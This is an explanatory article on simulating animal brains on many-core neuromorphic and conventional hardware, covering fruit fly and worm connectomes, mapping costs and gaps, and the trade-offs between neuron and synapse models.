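# Simulating animal brains on large arrays of simple processors

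## What it means to run a brain model on many simple processors

A brain model is a computer program that calculates, step by step, the electrical activity of a network of nerve cells. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, trace the modern effort to the 1940s and 1950s, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of simplified neurons and Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds built a small learning network out of vacuum tubes and motorized potentiometers. From the mid-2000s, engineers built computers for brain models out of thousands, and eventually millions, of small processors. SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester, has more than a million. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an entire adult fruit fly brain, about 140,000 neurons, which gave researchers a real brain of some size to simulate on these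 machines.

Neuroscientists want such models mainly to do experiments that would be impossible in a living animal. A much smaller group hopes to copy particular brains in full, which people informally call "uploading". Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on that goal.

### A circuit of four neurons

A neuron collects input on branching fibres called dendrites and sends its output along another fibre called the axon. The input changes the voltage across the cell's membrane. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron emits a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down the axon to other neurons. Spikes look much alike, so most models record only which neuron spiked and when.

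The axon meets the next cell at a synaptic contact, a junction that anatomists can count under a microscope. Two neurons often share many contacts. Modellers usually merge all the contacts from one neuron to another into a single connection and give it a weight, a number for how strongly a spike excites or inhibits the receiving neuron.

Take four made-up neurons, A, B, C and D. A makes 40 contacts on C and 20 on D, B makes 50 on C, and D makes 30 on C. D is inhibitory, which means that its spikes push the receiver away from its threshold. If each contact is worth 0.1 millivolts (mV), these 140 contacts shrink to four connections:

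| Connection | Synaptic contacts | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A to C | 40 | +4 mV |
| A to D | 20 | +2 mV |
| B to C | 50 | +5 mV |
| D to C | 30 | −3 mV |

In this toy model, the threshold is 7 mV above rest, every spike takes 1.8 milliseconds (ms) to arrive, and each neuron's voltage leaks about 5% of the way back to rest every ms. These values come from the fruit fly model that Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) ran on Intel chips in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*. Their equations spread each push over several ms, whereas the toy model applies it at once.

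Neuron A spikes at 0 ms. Its spike arrives at 1.8 ms, raising C by 4 mV and D by 2 mV. Neither reaches the 7 mV threshold, so neither spikes, and both begin to leak. B spikes at 3 ms, and its spike reaches C at 4.8 ms. C still holds 3.4 mV from A's spike, and B's adds 5 mV, taking it to 8.4 mV. C spikes and returns to rest. This result depends on the timing of the spikes as well as their weights. If B had spiked at 33 ms instead, almost all of the voltage from A's spike would have leaked away, and C would have peaked at 5.8 mV without spiking.

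The inhibitory neuron, D, can change the outcome. If other inputs have already brought D just below its threshold, A's spike makes D spike too, which lowers C by 3 mV at 3.6 ms. B's input then raises C only to 5.6 mV, so C does not spike. Real neurons also behave this way. *Neurophysics tutorial*, a set of teaching slides, includes a textbook figure in which two excitatory inputs together make a cell spike and an inhibitory input keeps the same cell below threshold.

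C receives three connections, so its fan-in is three. A sends two, so its fan-out is two. In a real brain these numbers are far larger. A single neuron in vertebrate cortex often connects to more than 10,000 others, according to Gerstner and Kistler's *Spiking Neuron Models*. The fly model of Wang and colleagues condenses some 50 million contacts into about 15 million connections, or a little over 100 per neuron on average, but some neurons have far more. The largest fan-in is 10,356 and the largest fan-out is 9,783.

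### What the machine does with a spike

We can now put A and B on one core, meaning one small processor, and C and D on another. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that simulators of this kind repeat, usually in steps of 0.1 ms. Each core first updates its own neurons, letting them leak and adding any input that is due, and makes a short list of the identity numbers of those that crossed threshold. The cores then exchange lists. Finally, each core delivers the spikes it has received. It looks up each sender in a table in its own memory to find that sender's connections to the core's neurons, then adds each connection's weight to a buffer, in the slot for the time the spike should arrive.

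When A spikes, the message between the two cores contains little more than "A". The second core stores the target neurons, voltage changes and delay (C, +4 mV; D, +2 mV; 1.8 ms). In *The SpiNNaker Project*, Furber, Galluppi and colleagues describe packets that identify the source neuron but contain no spike time, which is instead implied by when the packet arrives. This works because SpiNNaker was designed to run in real time, computing one second of model activity in one second.

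The usual measure of speed is the real-time factor, which Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, define as

real-time factor = time on the clock ÷ time in the model.

A factor of 20 means one second of brain activity takes 20 seconds to compute, and a factor of 0.05 means the machine runs 20 times faster than the brain.

A processor does no work on a connection until a spike arrives on it. This is called event-driven computation, and it saves a great deal of work because neurons are silent most of the time. Senk and colleagues report that ten seconds of activity in a widely used model of a patch of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons, contain some 2.47 million spikes. That is about three spikes per neuron per second, or one in every 3,000 or so steps of 0.1 ms. But each spike goes out along nearly 4,000 connections, so the same ten seconds require about 9.6 billion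 deliveries. Each delivery is a single addition at a memory address that can't be predicted in advance.

### Why an array of small processors

Neurons are slow compared with electronics, so one simple core can simulate many of them. SpiNNaker's cores run at around 200 megahertz, which gives each one 200,000 clock cycles per millisecond. The paper *Structural Plasticity on the SpiNNaker Many-Core Neuromorphic System* puts the theoretical capacity of one core at 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each, running in real time with 1 ms steps. Each neuron then has about 200 cycles per step, including those used to deliver its inputs. Simulating a bigger brain requires more cores. The slides of a talk by Furber (2013), the Manchester engineer who conceived SpiNNaker, state the principle as "processors are free", with energy as the real cost of computation.

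Memory access is the other reason to use many simple processors. A core that keeps its neurons' connections in fast memory beside it can find them in a short and constant time, however scattered they are. Computers built along these lines for networks of spiking neurons are called neuromorphic hardware.

An ordinary processor, or CPU, has a few powerful cores, which keep recently used data in small, fast caches and fetch everything else from a large memory further away. This suits programs that reuse the same data or read it in order. In a brain model, it is hard to predict which neurons will spike next, so the connections needed are often not in the cache. Schöfmann and colleagues write that waiting for data dominates the running time, and that simple neurons make this worse because they leave the cores little arithmetic to do in the meantime. Clusters of CPUs also have a communication problem.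 Furber explains in an article for *ERCIM News* that supercomputer networks are good at moving large blocks of data quickly between two cores, but a brain model produces huge numbers of tiny messages, each with many destinations.

A graphics processor, or GPU, has thousands of arithmetic units, and groups of them carry out the same instruction at the same time on neighbouring numbers. It works best on the dense, regular tables of numbers common in modern machine learning, and it gains surprisingly little speed from skipping inactive neurons. *Collapse or Preserve* (2026) reports tests on a 40-core Apple GPU with a network in which about 90% of the entries at each step were zero, so skipping the zeros could in principle have made it ten times faster. Picking out only the active entries was slower than multiplying everything in every configuration. Another method ran 1.28 times faster, but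 only because it handled several time steps together. The network was of a kind used for images, with far more regular wiring than a brain has, so the same approach seems unlikely to do better on a fly brain.

Wang and colleagues place neuromorphic machines between these two designs, with more cores than a CPU cluster and more tolerance for irregular wiring than a GPU. The argument is reasonable, but the record is mixed. In 2018 SpiNNaker needed 20 seconds to compute each second of the cortical model, while a CPU cluster needed about 2.5 and a single GPU about 1.8. The GPU figure comes from *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions* (Knight and Nowotny, 2018). SpiNNaker reached real time a year later, but GPUs and then CPUs overtook it. In 2023 a cluster of FPGAs (chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture) ran the model 20 times faster than real time.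 When Senk and colleagues plotted speed against energy, the results grouped by year of publication rather than by technology.

The part of the original argument that favors keeping memory close to computation looks strong, but the case for purpose-built neural chips is weaker, at least on speed. Schöfmann and colleagues reached 22.7 times real time on four Graphcore processors, which are commercial machine-learning chips with a large amount of memory beside every core but no special circuits for neurons. Ordinary cores can also gain from better handling of scattered data. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) reports that a small cluster of general-purpose cores, with added instructions for fetching such data, outperformed Intel's first Loihi neuromorphic chip by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4, depending on numerical precision.

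### Simulation and emulation

A brain model's speed does not show whether it is a good copy of a brain. To judge that, most writers use a distinction that Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew in *Whole Brain Emulation* between a simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, and an emulation, which mimics the internal causes of those results at some suitable level of description. The term "emulation" comes from computer science, where an emulator reproduces what another machine's processor and memory do with their data but ignores the electronics underneath.

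Sandberg and Bostrom also give a strict version. Describe the original system by a state x, a rule f that takes the present state and input I to the next state, and a rule g that turns the state into output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t)).

The model has its own state X and its own rules F and G. It simulates the original if it produces the same outputs, within a tolerance, when given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the original if F is also the same as f, after a one-to-one relabelling of the states. In the circuit above, a table that listed C's spikes for every possible pattern of spikes from A and B would be a simulation. A program that tracked the voltages of all four neurons would be an emulation at the level of whole neurons, though not at the level of the molecules in their membranes.

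Brains probably fail the strict test because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences at the start grow until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the same distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

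Their report grades models on seven scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the range of cell types and the capacity to learn, and sets a minimum for calling a model an emulation. It measures how closely a model matches the animal separately, so a model that meets the minimum can still be a poor one. Max Schons, who co-wrote the report, gives a shorter list in his essay *Building Brains on a Computer*: a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with activity. He writes that no existing model has all of them.

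Papers use "whole brain" inconsistently. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve it for models that include at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain. This is a useful minimum, but it doesn't require the connections between neurons to be accurate, so a model with enough neurons and guessed connections would meet it.

### From a brain to a claim about one

Simulating a real brain follows a rough order. Researchers must record activity in the living animal before they fix and slice its brain to map the wiring. Modellers then choose equations for the neurons and synapses, count the connections to estimate the memory and message traffic they will need, and divide the model among a machine's cores. They may go on to try something larger. At some point they have to compare the model's output with the animal. Whether such a system could be sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good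 or bad, is best considered after that comparison, because much of the answer depends on what the model contains and how well it works.

Most announcements cover only part of this sequence, and three questions usually reveal which part. The first is whose brain the wiring came from. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain. According to Schons, they extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, at a resolution a million times coarser than the width of a cell. Some announcements involve no wiring at all. The University of Manchester's *'Human brain' supercomputer with 1 million processors switched on for first time* announced a machine, SpiNNaker, rather than a model of anyone's brain, and Furber himself has written that it cannot model anything approaching the scale of the human brain.

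Brain simulations can leave out important features of real brains. The Fudan model had an average of 600 synapses per neuron, which Schons says is five to ten times too few. The fly model that a Berkeley group published in 2024 has much better wiring, taken from an actual fly. But Schons notes that most of the virtual brain was silenced during the feeding test, and that the model did not learn or fly.

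The word "validated" can mislead, because researchers may have tested a model against a real animal or only against another simulation. The Berkeley group compared its model with activity in real flies during feeding and grooming. When Wang and colleagues moved that model onto Intel's chips, they checked the spikes against an earlier software version of the same model, which they called the "ground truth". That check suited their purpose, which was to find out whether the chips computed the model correctly, but it could not show whether the model was right about the fly.

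## Getting the wiring: which animals have been mapped, and what a map leaves out

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synaptic contacts between them. Anatomists have finished connectomes for one species of worm, for fruit fly larvae and for adult fruit flies of both sexes. They have not yet finished one for any vertebrate, though the larval zebrafish connectome is close to complete. A connectome shows which neurons contact which, and how many times, but most of the other numbers in a brain model have to come from other sources.

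### How anatomists make a connectome

The largest finished map covers the brain and nerve cord (the insect version of a spinal cord) of an adult male fruit fly. Modellers call it MaleCNS, where CNS stands for "central nervous system". *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for almost every step of making the map.

Anatomists can map the wiring only in a dead animal. They fix the tissue with chemicals that hold the cells in place, slice it, and image it with an electron microscope, because the finest branches of a neuron are too thin for an ordinary light microscope to separate. According to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, the MaleCNS team cut a nervous system the size of a poppy seed into 66 pieces, which seven microscopes imaged over 13 months. Each microscope repeatedly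 scanned the surface of a piece and shaved off a layer about 8 nanometres (nm) thick. This produced a three-dimensional image of 160 trillion cubes, each 8 nm across. Other projects, including the one behind the female fly map, cut the whole brain into ultrathin slices before imaging them one by one.

Software then puts the images back together. The cut faces of neighbouring pieces don't quite meet, so the team used a generative AI model to fill in the tissue across each seam, as Michał Januszewski of Google Research explains in IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. A second program traces each neuron by starting from a single point in the image and finding every other point that belongs to the same cell, as *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes. A third looks for synapses, and found 46 million places where a neuron sends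 signals and 312 million where one receives them, since a single sending site in a fly usually faces several receivers. Berg and colleagues estimate that about 18% of the detections were false and that the program missed about 19% of the real sites.

Human proofreaders correct the tracing where it has split one neuron into fragments or merged two into one. Proofreading MaleCNS took about 44 person-years. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is a little under half an hour per neuron, in line with the 20 to 30 minutes that Schons gives for a fly neuron. A mouse neuron is much bigger and can take 40 hours or more. At that rate, proofreading the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would take about 1.5 million person-years.

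Even a connectome described as complete has gaps. Berg and colleagues are confident that they found essentially all the neurons they could trace, partly because 98.9% of the cell nuclei in the images belong to a proofread neuron. But only 40.1% of the detected contacts have a proofread neuron at both ends. Most of the others lead to twigs that nobody has attached to a cell. A model built from the map therefore leaves out about 60% of the contacts the software found. The modeller can compensate by strengthening the remaining contacts if the losses are even across neuron types. But if some types lose more twigs than others, the model's circuits will be out of balance, and the modeller can't tell from the map alone by how much.

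### What it costs

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. That comes to about $5 million for the worm and $10 million for a zebrafish larva with 100,000 neurons. The zebrafish figure is plausible, since according to Schons one such project, which also recorded the fish's brain activity, has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

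Schons cites a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, which estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading the map would cost $7–21 billion. He now thinks $100 million and five years could be enough for both. Much of the saving would come from PATHFINDER, a Google tracing program that he says cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. Nobody has yet tried the program on anything close to a whole mouse brain. To map a human brain for about a billion dollars, the cost would have to fall to one cent per neuron.

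### Which animals have maps

The table gives the size of each nervous system and the state of its map. The fly larva figures come from the map that Michael Winding and colleagues published in 2023.

| Animal | Neurons | Synaptic contacts | State of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About 5,000, plus 2,000 onto muscles | First map in 1986; about ten more since |
| Fruit fly larva, brain | About 3,000 | About 550,000 | Finished in 2023 |
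| Adult female fly, brain (FlyWire) | 139,255 | 54.5 million | Finished; published in 2024 |
| Adult male fly, brain and nerve cord (MaleCNS) | About 166,700 | 125 million between proofread neurons | Finished; published in *Cell* in September 2026 |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | No final count | Whole brain imaged and traced; proofreading under way |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 523 million in one cubic millimetre | About 0.2% imaged and traced, with few neurons proofread |
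| Human | About 86 billion | No count for the whole brain | One cubic millimetre imaged; 104 neurons proofread |

Zanichelli and colleagues give two very different figures for the share of the human brain in that last sample, 0.00007% and 0.000001%. The first is consistent with a brain volume of a little over a million cubic millimetres.

In June 2026 a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord together, with around 160,000 neurons (Business News This Week, *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and 'Spinal Cord'*). The Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, which led the MaleCNS project, plans to map *Danionella*, a tiny fish that stays transparent as an adult. One of Janelia's leaders called the plan "a big, risky bet" (Texas Public Radio, *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?*, 2026).

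### Why the counts disagree

Other sources give different numbers for these animals, though some of the differences are trivial. Zanichelli and colleagues say the worm has 300 neurons, while most writers say 302. Berg and colleagues reported 166,691 neurons for MaleCNS in their preprint, and the abstract of the published version gives 166,700.

The number of neurons in the female fly's brain map depends on the release. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presented the map, and FlyWire, the project's website, lists 139,255 proofread neurons for that paper. An earlier release, version 630, had 127,978. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* explains that most of the missing cells were photoreceptors, light-sensing cells in the eye. A model can therefore have about 11,000 fewer neurons than the current map because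 it was built on the earlier release, not because its makers made a mistake.

Confusion between contacts and connections causes much larger discrepancies. Texas Public Radio describes FlyWire's 54.5 million contacts as "connections", but they merge into about 15 million connections. Many researchers drop the weakest connections, because a single contact may be an error of the detection software. The software's developers claim about 95% accuracy if users ignore connections of fewer than five contacts, according to *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology*. The current release has 2,701,601 connections after the weak ones are removed. The filter deletes more than 80% of the connections, so comparing two fly models requires knowing whether both used it.

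Published connection counts for the male fly vary even more widely. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* counts the receiving sites that the software detected. Januszewski and Jain give 125 million and Innovate UK gives 124 million, which match the 40.1% of those sites that join two proofread neurons. Merging these contacts leaves 25.6 million connections. The New Indian Express also reports 289 neurons unique to males, but the published abstract gives 289 male-specific types of neuron, and a type can include many neurons.

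Much of the difference in synapse counts between MaleCNS, which maps a male fly, and FlyWire, which maps a female, probably comes from the teams' use of different microscopes and software. The counts therefore don't show that male flies have twice as many synapses as females. MaleCNS also includes the nerve cord, but this adds too few neurons to explain the gap. The difference matters to modellers because many fly models give every contact the same strength. MaleCNS has about 750 contacts per neuron and FlyWire about 390, so a strength chosen for FlyWire would give a typical neuron in MaleCNS almost twice the input.

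### What the images don't show

An electron microscope produces greyscale pictures of cell structure. These show where two neurons meet, but very little about the molecules that determine what happens there.

The most obvious thing a map leaves out is the strength of each connection, which depends on how much transmitter (signalling chemical) the sending neuron releases and how the receiving neuron responds. Modellers usually assume that strength is proportional to the number of synapses between the two neurons. For the worm, Steven Cook and colleagues (2019) estimated it from the size of each synapse, measured by the number of consecutive slices it spanned.

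The images also often leave it uncertain whether a connection excites or inhibits, which is called its sign. FlyWire lists a main transmitter for most neurons, but software predicted these from how the synapses look. The modeller still has to guess the sign from the transmitter, and the same chemical can excite one cell and inhibit another, depending on their receptors. Glutamate mostly excites in the human brain, but Berg and colleagues describe a fly neuron that uses it to inhibit.

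Ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane, are also too small to identify. They determine a neuron's threshold, how fast it leaks, and whether it spikes at all, so two neurons with identical wiring can respond differently to the same input.

Some signals don't cross the contacts that a connectome lists. The fly maps lack gap junctions, which are pores that let current flow directly between two neurons. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, the neuroscientist Eve Marder warns that a map without gap junctions misses many parallel pathways. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and small proteins called neuropeptides, can spread through the tissue and change the behavior of many neurons at once. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, appear in the images but not in the wiring tables, and researchers don't know how much a model loses by omitting them. A connectome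 also records a single moment, so it contains no rule for how connections change when the animal learns.

Scientists have argued for years about how much the missing information matters. In 2012 Sebastian Seung, who later co-led FlyWire, publicly debated J. Anthony Movshon of New York University, who held that even a complete wiring diagram would not explain how a brain produces behavior. There is now evidence for both sides. Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin at Stanford recorded from cells in the fly's visual system and found that types with similar wiring did not necessarily respond alike. But Srinivas Turaga's group at Janelia built 50 models of the same system from a connectome and adjusted them to process moving images as well as a fly does. The models' activity agreed almost entirely with recordings from 26 earlier studies.

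Turaga's result suggests that wiring can narrow the possibilities enough for one more piece of information, in this case the circuit's task, to determine much of what the wiring leaves open. That is encouraging, but this circuit's task was already well understood, and nobody can specify the task so clearly for most of the brain.

Better data would reduce the guesswork. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue to as much as 20 times its normal size, so a light microscope can resolve synapses while coloured labels mark particular proteins. Schons describes another approach, in which a collaboration between Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva during behavioural tasks and then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. A modeller could use the recordings to estimate the connection strengths that the images don't determine.

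### Forty years with the worm's wiring

*C. elegans* is the natural animal for testing how much a wiring diagram helps a modeller, because researchers have had its diagram since 1986. John White and colleagues spent 15 years making it. They had hoped to use a computer, but its 64 kilobytes of memory were too little for the job, so they traced the neurons by hand in coloured pen on printed photographs. They also had to combine images from five animals, including a larva and a male. Later maps of individual worms showed that as many as 40 to 50% of the connections can differ from one animal to another.

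OpenWorm, an open-science project launched in 2011, set out to use this map to build a digital animal, simulating everything from the ion channels in single cells to the movement of the body. Its members wrote software that could simulate the nervous system at several levels of detail, and built a simulated body with muscles that the simulated nervous system could control. They planned to check the results against films of real worms and recordings of the worms' neurons.

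The simulated worm can crawl, but it doesn't find food by smell, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn, as real worms do. In the main version, signals ran from the nervous system to the body but not back, so the simulated worm couldn't sense its own movements. Zanichelli and colleagues blame the project's difficulties chiefly on missing data. Researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels directly, so the modellers borrowed values from other species. Recordings of the whole nervous system were also scarce, because a crawling worm bends and twists too much for software to keep track of its neurons. The best recordings still cover only about half of the neurons. Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, argued in 2021 that the field also needed a single institute, since no one laboratory had all the necessary skills.

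Critics of brain emulation often point out that no one has built a working simulation of the worm, despite having its connectome. Schons reasonably replies that small animals can be harder to record than large ones, but the failure is still evidence against the view that a connectome is enough. It is weaker evidence that a fly can't be simulated. Most worm neurons seem to communicate through smooth changes in voltage, without spikes, and the worm relies heavily on neuropeptides. A fly should be easier to model in at least the first respect.

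The most advanced embodied model so far is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It builds on OpenWorm's cell shapes and body and adds the missing feedback, so the worm's movements change what it senses. The model has 96 muscles and 136 neurons, which are divided into segments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long. The one behavior it reproduces well is zigzagging towards an attractive chemical. Removing the synapses or the gap junctions impaired the worm's forward movement.

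It is harder to say how much of this came from the biology. Zhao and colleagues checked five neurons against electrical recordings of real cells and assigned values to the rest by group. They then adjusted the synapses until activity across the network resembled recordings from real worms, without requiring each synapse to match its known transmitter. The resemblance shows that the fitting worked, but many other sets of synapses might have fitted just as well.

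Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict the worm's activity from recordings alone, without simulating its cells. With data from 284 worms, the networks could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. If the trend in their results holds, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

Stimulating neurons shows more directly how they affect one another. Researchers can engineer neurons to fire when light hits them and to glow when they are active, then switch on one cell and watch the others. Randi and colleagues (2023) did this for 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head, about a quarter of all ordered pairs in the animal. The signals often took routes the anatomy didn't predict, partly because neuropeptides carried them outside the synapses. This is the clearest evidence that the worm's wiring diagram is an incomplete guide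 to how its neurons interact.

Haspel and colleagues (2023) have proposed extending such experiments until they can describe how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, and then building a simulation from the measurements. They would have to stimulate neurons in combination as well as one at a time, because a neuron may need several inputs to spike, as C needs both A and B in the four-neuron circuit described earlier. There are far too many combinations to test them all. Haspel and colleagues expect the project to need thousands of hours of experiments, but they have not published a detailed plan or a budget.

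## Choosing equations for neurons and synapses

Besides the wiring, a brain model needs equations for its neurons and its synapses. Neuron models range from a single line of arithmetic to thousands of coupled equations per cell.

### Neuron models, from cheap to costly

The best-known comparison of neuron models is Izhikevich's *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (2004). He listed 20 ways that real neurons respond to injected current and checked which ones each model could reproduce. He also counted the floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications, that each model needs to simulate one neuron for 1 ms.

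The leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron, the kind in the four-neuron circuit, is the cheapest. Its one variable is the voltage v:

τ dv/dt = −(v − v_rest) + I.

Here I is the input, and τ sets how slowly the voltage leaks. After a spike, v returns to a reset value. Updating v once per millisecond takes four operations and a comparison with the threshold. An LIF neuron spikes steadily under constant input, spikes faster when the input is stronger, and responds more strongly to inputs that arrive close together. But its voltage is its only record of the past, and its threshold is fixed. It can't fire in bursts, slow down under constant input as many cortical neurons do, or spike when inhibition ends.

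Izhikevich's own model adds a second variable, u, which stands for the slower processes that bring a neuron back to rest:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I, du/dt = a(bv − u).

When v reaches 30 mV, the peak of the spike, v drops to c and u rises by d. With suitable values for a, b, c and d, the model can produce all 20 behaviors using 13 operations per ms. But these four values don't correspond to anything an experimenter can measure in a cell, so a modeller has to find them by matching firing patterns.

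The Hodgkin–Huxley model of 1952 represents the ion channels themselves. It came from experiments on the giant axon of the squid, and its voltage equation adds up the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a leak:

C dv/dt = I − g_Na m³h(v − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(v − E_K) − g_L(v − E_L).

Here C is the membrane's capacitance, each g is the conductance of one kind of channel when fully open, and each E is the voltage at which that channel's current stops. The variables m, h and n describe how far the channels' gates are open, and each has its own equation. The model reproduces both the shape and timing of a spike, and most of its parameters can be measured. Izhikevich estimated that simulating 1 ms of the model takes 1,200 operations.

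All three models treat the neuron as a single point. A multi-compartment model divides it into segments, each with its own channels, and current flows between neighbouring segments. This allows, for example, a spike to start in one dendrite without spreading to the whole cell. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments are thought to be enough in many situations, but some models have thousands. According to *Analytic Performance Modeling and Analysis of Detailed Neuron Simulations* (2019), one neuron can require up to 20,000 differential equations.

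| Model | Operations per ms | What it reproduces | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIF | 4 | Steady spiking, summing of inputs | Bursts, adaptation, moving threshold |
| Izhikevich | 13 | All 20 firing behaviors, with tuning | Ion channels, cell shape |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1,200 | Spike shape, effects of particular channels | Cell shape |
| Five compartments, each Hodgkin–Huxley | About 6,000 | Some processing within dendrites | Fine branches, chemistry inside the cell |

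The last figure is five times the one above it and does not include the current between segments. A simulation could in principle also model the atoms in each channel, but such simulations rarely cover more than a few millionths of a second.

These counts have been repeated for two decades, but they exaggerate the differences because Izhikevich assumed steps of 1 ms for the LIF model and his own, and 0.1 ms for Hodgkin–Huxley. At 0.1 ms, the step that many network simulators use for every model, LIF needs 40 operations and Izhikevich's model 130, so Hodgkin–Huxley needs about nine times as many operations as Izhikevich's model, rather than 90 times as many. Skocik and Long, in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, worked out how small the steps had to be for each model to give accurate results. They concluded that Hodgkin–Huxley and Izhikevich neurons need about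 the same amount of computation, and that LIF still needs the least.

Izhikevich wrote that the LIF model "should be avoided by all means" unless the aim is to prove theorems. He was recommending his own model in its place, but the criticism is fair for cortex, where bursts and adaptation are common. Whole-brain modellers still use LIF because it is fast. For a fly, LIF also makes sense because nobody has measured the firing patterns of most of its neurons, so a richer model would mostly add parameters that modellers would have to guess.

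Solving the neuron equations is also a small part of the computation, because each neuron in the cortical circuit described earlier receives about 12 spikes per ms, and the processor has to handle each one.

### Synapse models

The simplest synapse is a fixed weight that acts immediately, as in the four-neuron circuit. It requires one stored number per connection and one addition per spike.

Real synapses produce a response that rises and fades over several milliseconds. Modellers describe it with an exponential decay, or with a curve that rises before it decays, such as a difference of two exponentials. If all the synapses on a neuron fade at the same rate, the machine can add their effects into one running total and let the total decay. This requires an extra variable for each neuron but none for each connection.

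A synapse's response can be modeled as a current, which has the same effect whatever the receiving neuron's voltage, or as a conductance, whose effect shrinks as the voltage approaches a limit set by the type of channel. Conductances are more realistic but need more computation. The choice also affects how well a model runs on ordinary processors, whose cores share a path to memory. *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (2019) compared three kinds of model and found that the choice between current and conductance affected when that path became saturated more than the detail of the neuron's shape did.

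Many synapses weaken or strengthen for up to a few seconds after use. In a common model by Tsodyks and Markram, each synapse has a pool of transmitter. Each spike releases a fixed fraction of what is left, and the pool slowly refills. If the fraction is one half, a second spike that follows immediately has half the effect of the first, and a third has a quarter. In general, the machine must store the state of each synapse as well as its weight, and update both that state and the receiving neuron when a spike arrives.

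Changes in connection strength that last for hours or longer are called long-term plasticity, and most neuroscientists think they underlie learning. The usual rule in spiking models is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP. A connection strengthens when the sender spikes within a few tens of ms before the receiver, and weakens when the order is reversed. The machine therefore has to track spikes at both ends of the connection and write new weights to memory. Simple versions of STDP fail to match experiments in which neurons fire quickly or in bursts, so more elaborate versions follow three or more spikes at a time or simulate the calcium flowing into the synapse.

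No table like Izhikevich's exists for synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues note that researchers have published much less on how much computation synapse models require than on how much neuron models require, even though synapses often account for most of the total.

### A whole fly brain in two equations

The fly model from Berkeley shows how far the cheap end of both lists can go. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built it from 127,400 neurons in an early release of the FlyWire map. Every neuron is an LIF neuron with the same constants, and every synapse has a fixed weight and an exponentially fading response. With v measured from rest, the equations are

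dv/dt = (g − v)/20 ms, dg/dt = −g/5 ms.

The variable g is the neuron's total input, in mV. A spike takes 1.8 ms to arrive and then adds the connection's weight to g. When v reaches 7 mV, the receiving neuron spikes, v and g both return to zero, and the neuron can't respond for 2.2 ms. Shiu and colleagues took all these constants from earlier recordings and models of flies.

The weight of a connection is its number of synaptic contacts times 0.275 mV, positive if the connection is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. To choose the sign, Shiu and colleagues used software predictions of the transmitter at each synapse. If more than half of a neuron's output sites appeared to release GABA or glutamate, they made all of its connections inhibitory. Otherwise they made them all excitatory, even for neurons that release dopamine or serotonin, transmitters whose real effects are slower and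 more varied. In FlyWire, the predicted transmitter is acetylcholine for 55% of neurons, glutamate for 24%, GABA for 14% and something else for 7%.

Suppose one neuron makes 100 excitatory contacts on another, giving the connection a weight of 27.5 mV, and spikes at 0 ms and 10 ms.

| Time | Event | Input g | Voltage v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 ms | First spike arrives | 27.5 mV | 0 mV |
| 11.0 ms | Voltage peaks and starts to fall | 4.3 mV | 4.3 mV |
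| 11.8 ms | Second spike arrives | 3.7 + 27.5 = 31.2 mV | 4.3 mV |
| 14.9 ms | Voltage reaches threshold; neuron spikes | 16.9 mV, then 0 | 7 mV, then 0 |
| 17.1 ms | Neuron can respond again | 0 mV | 0 mV |

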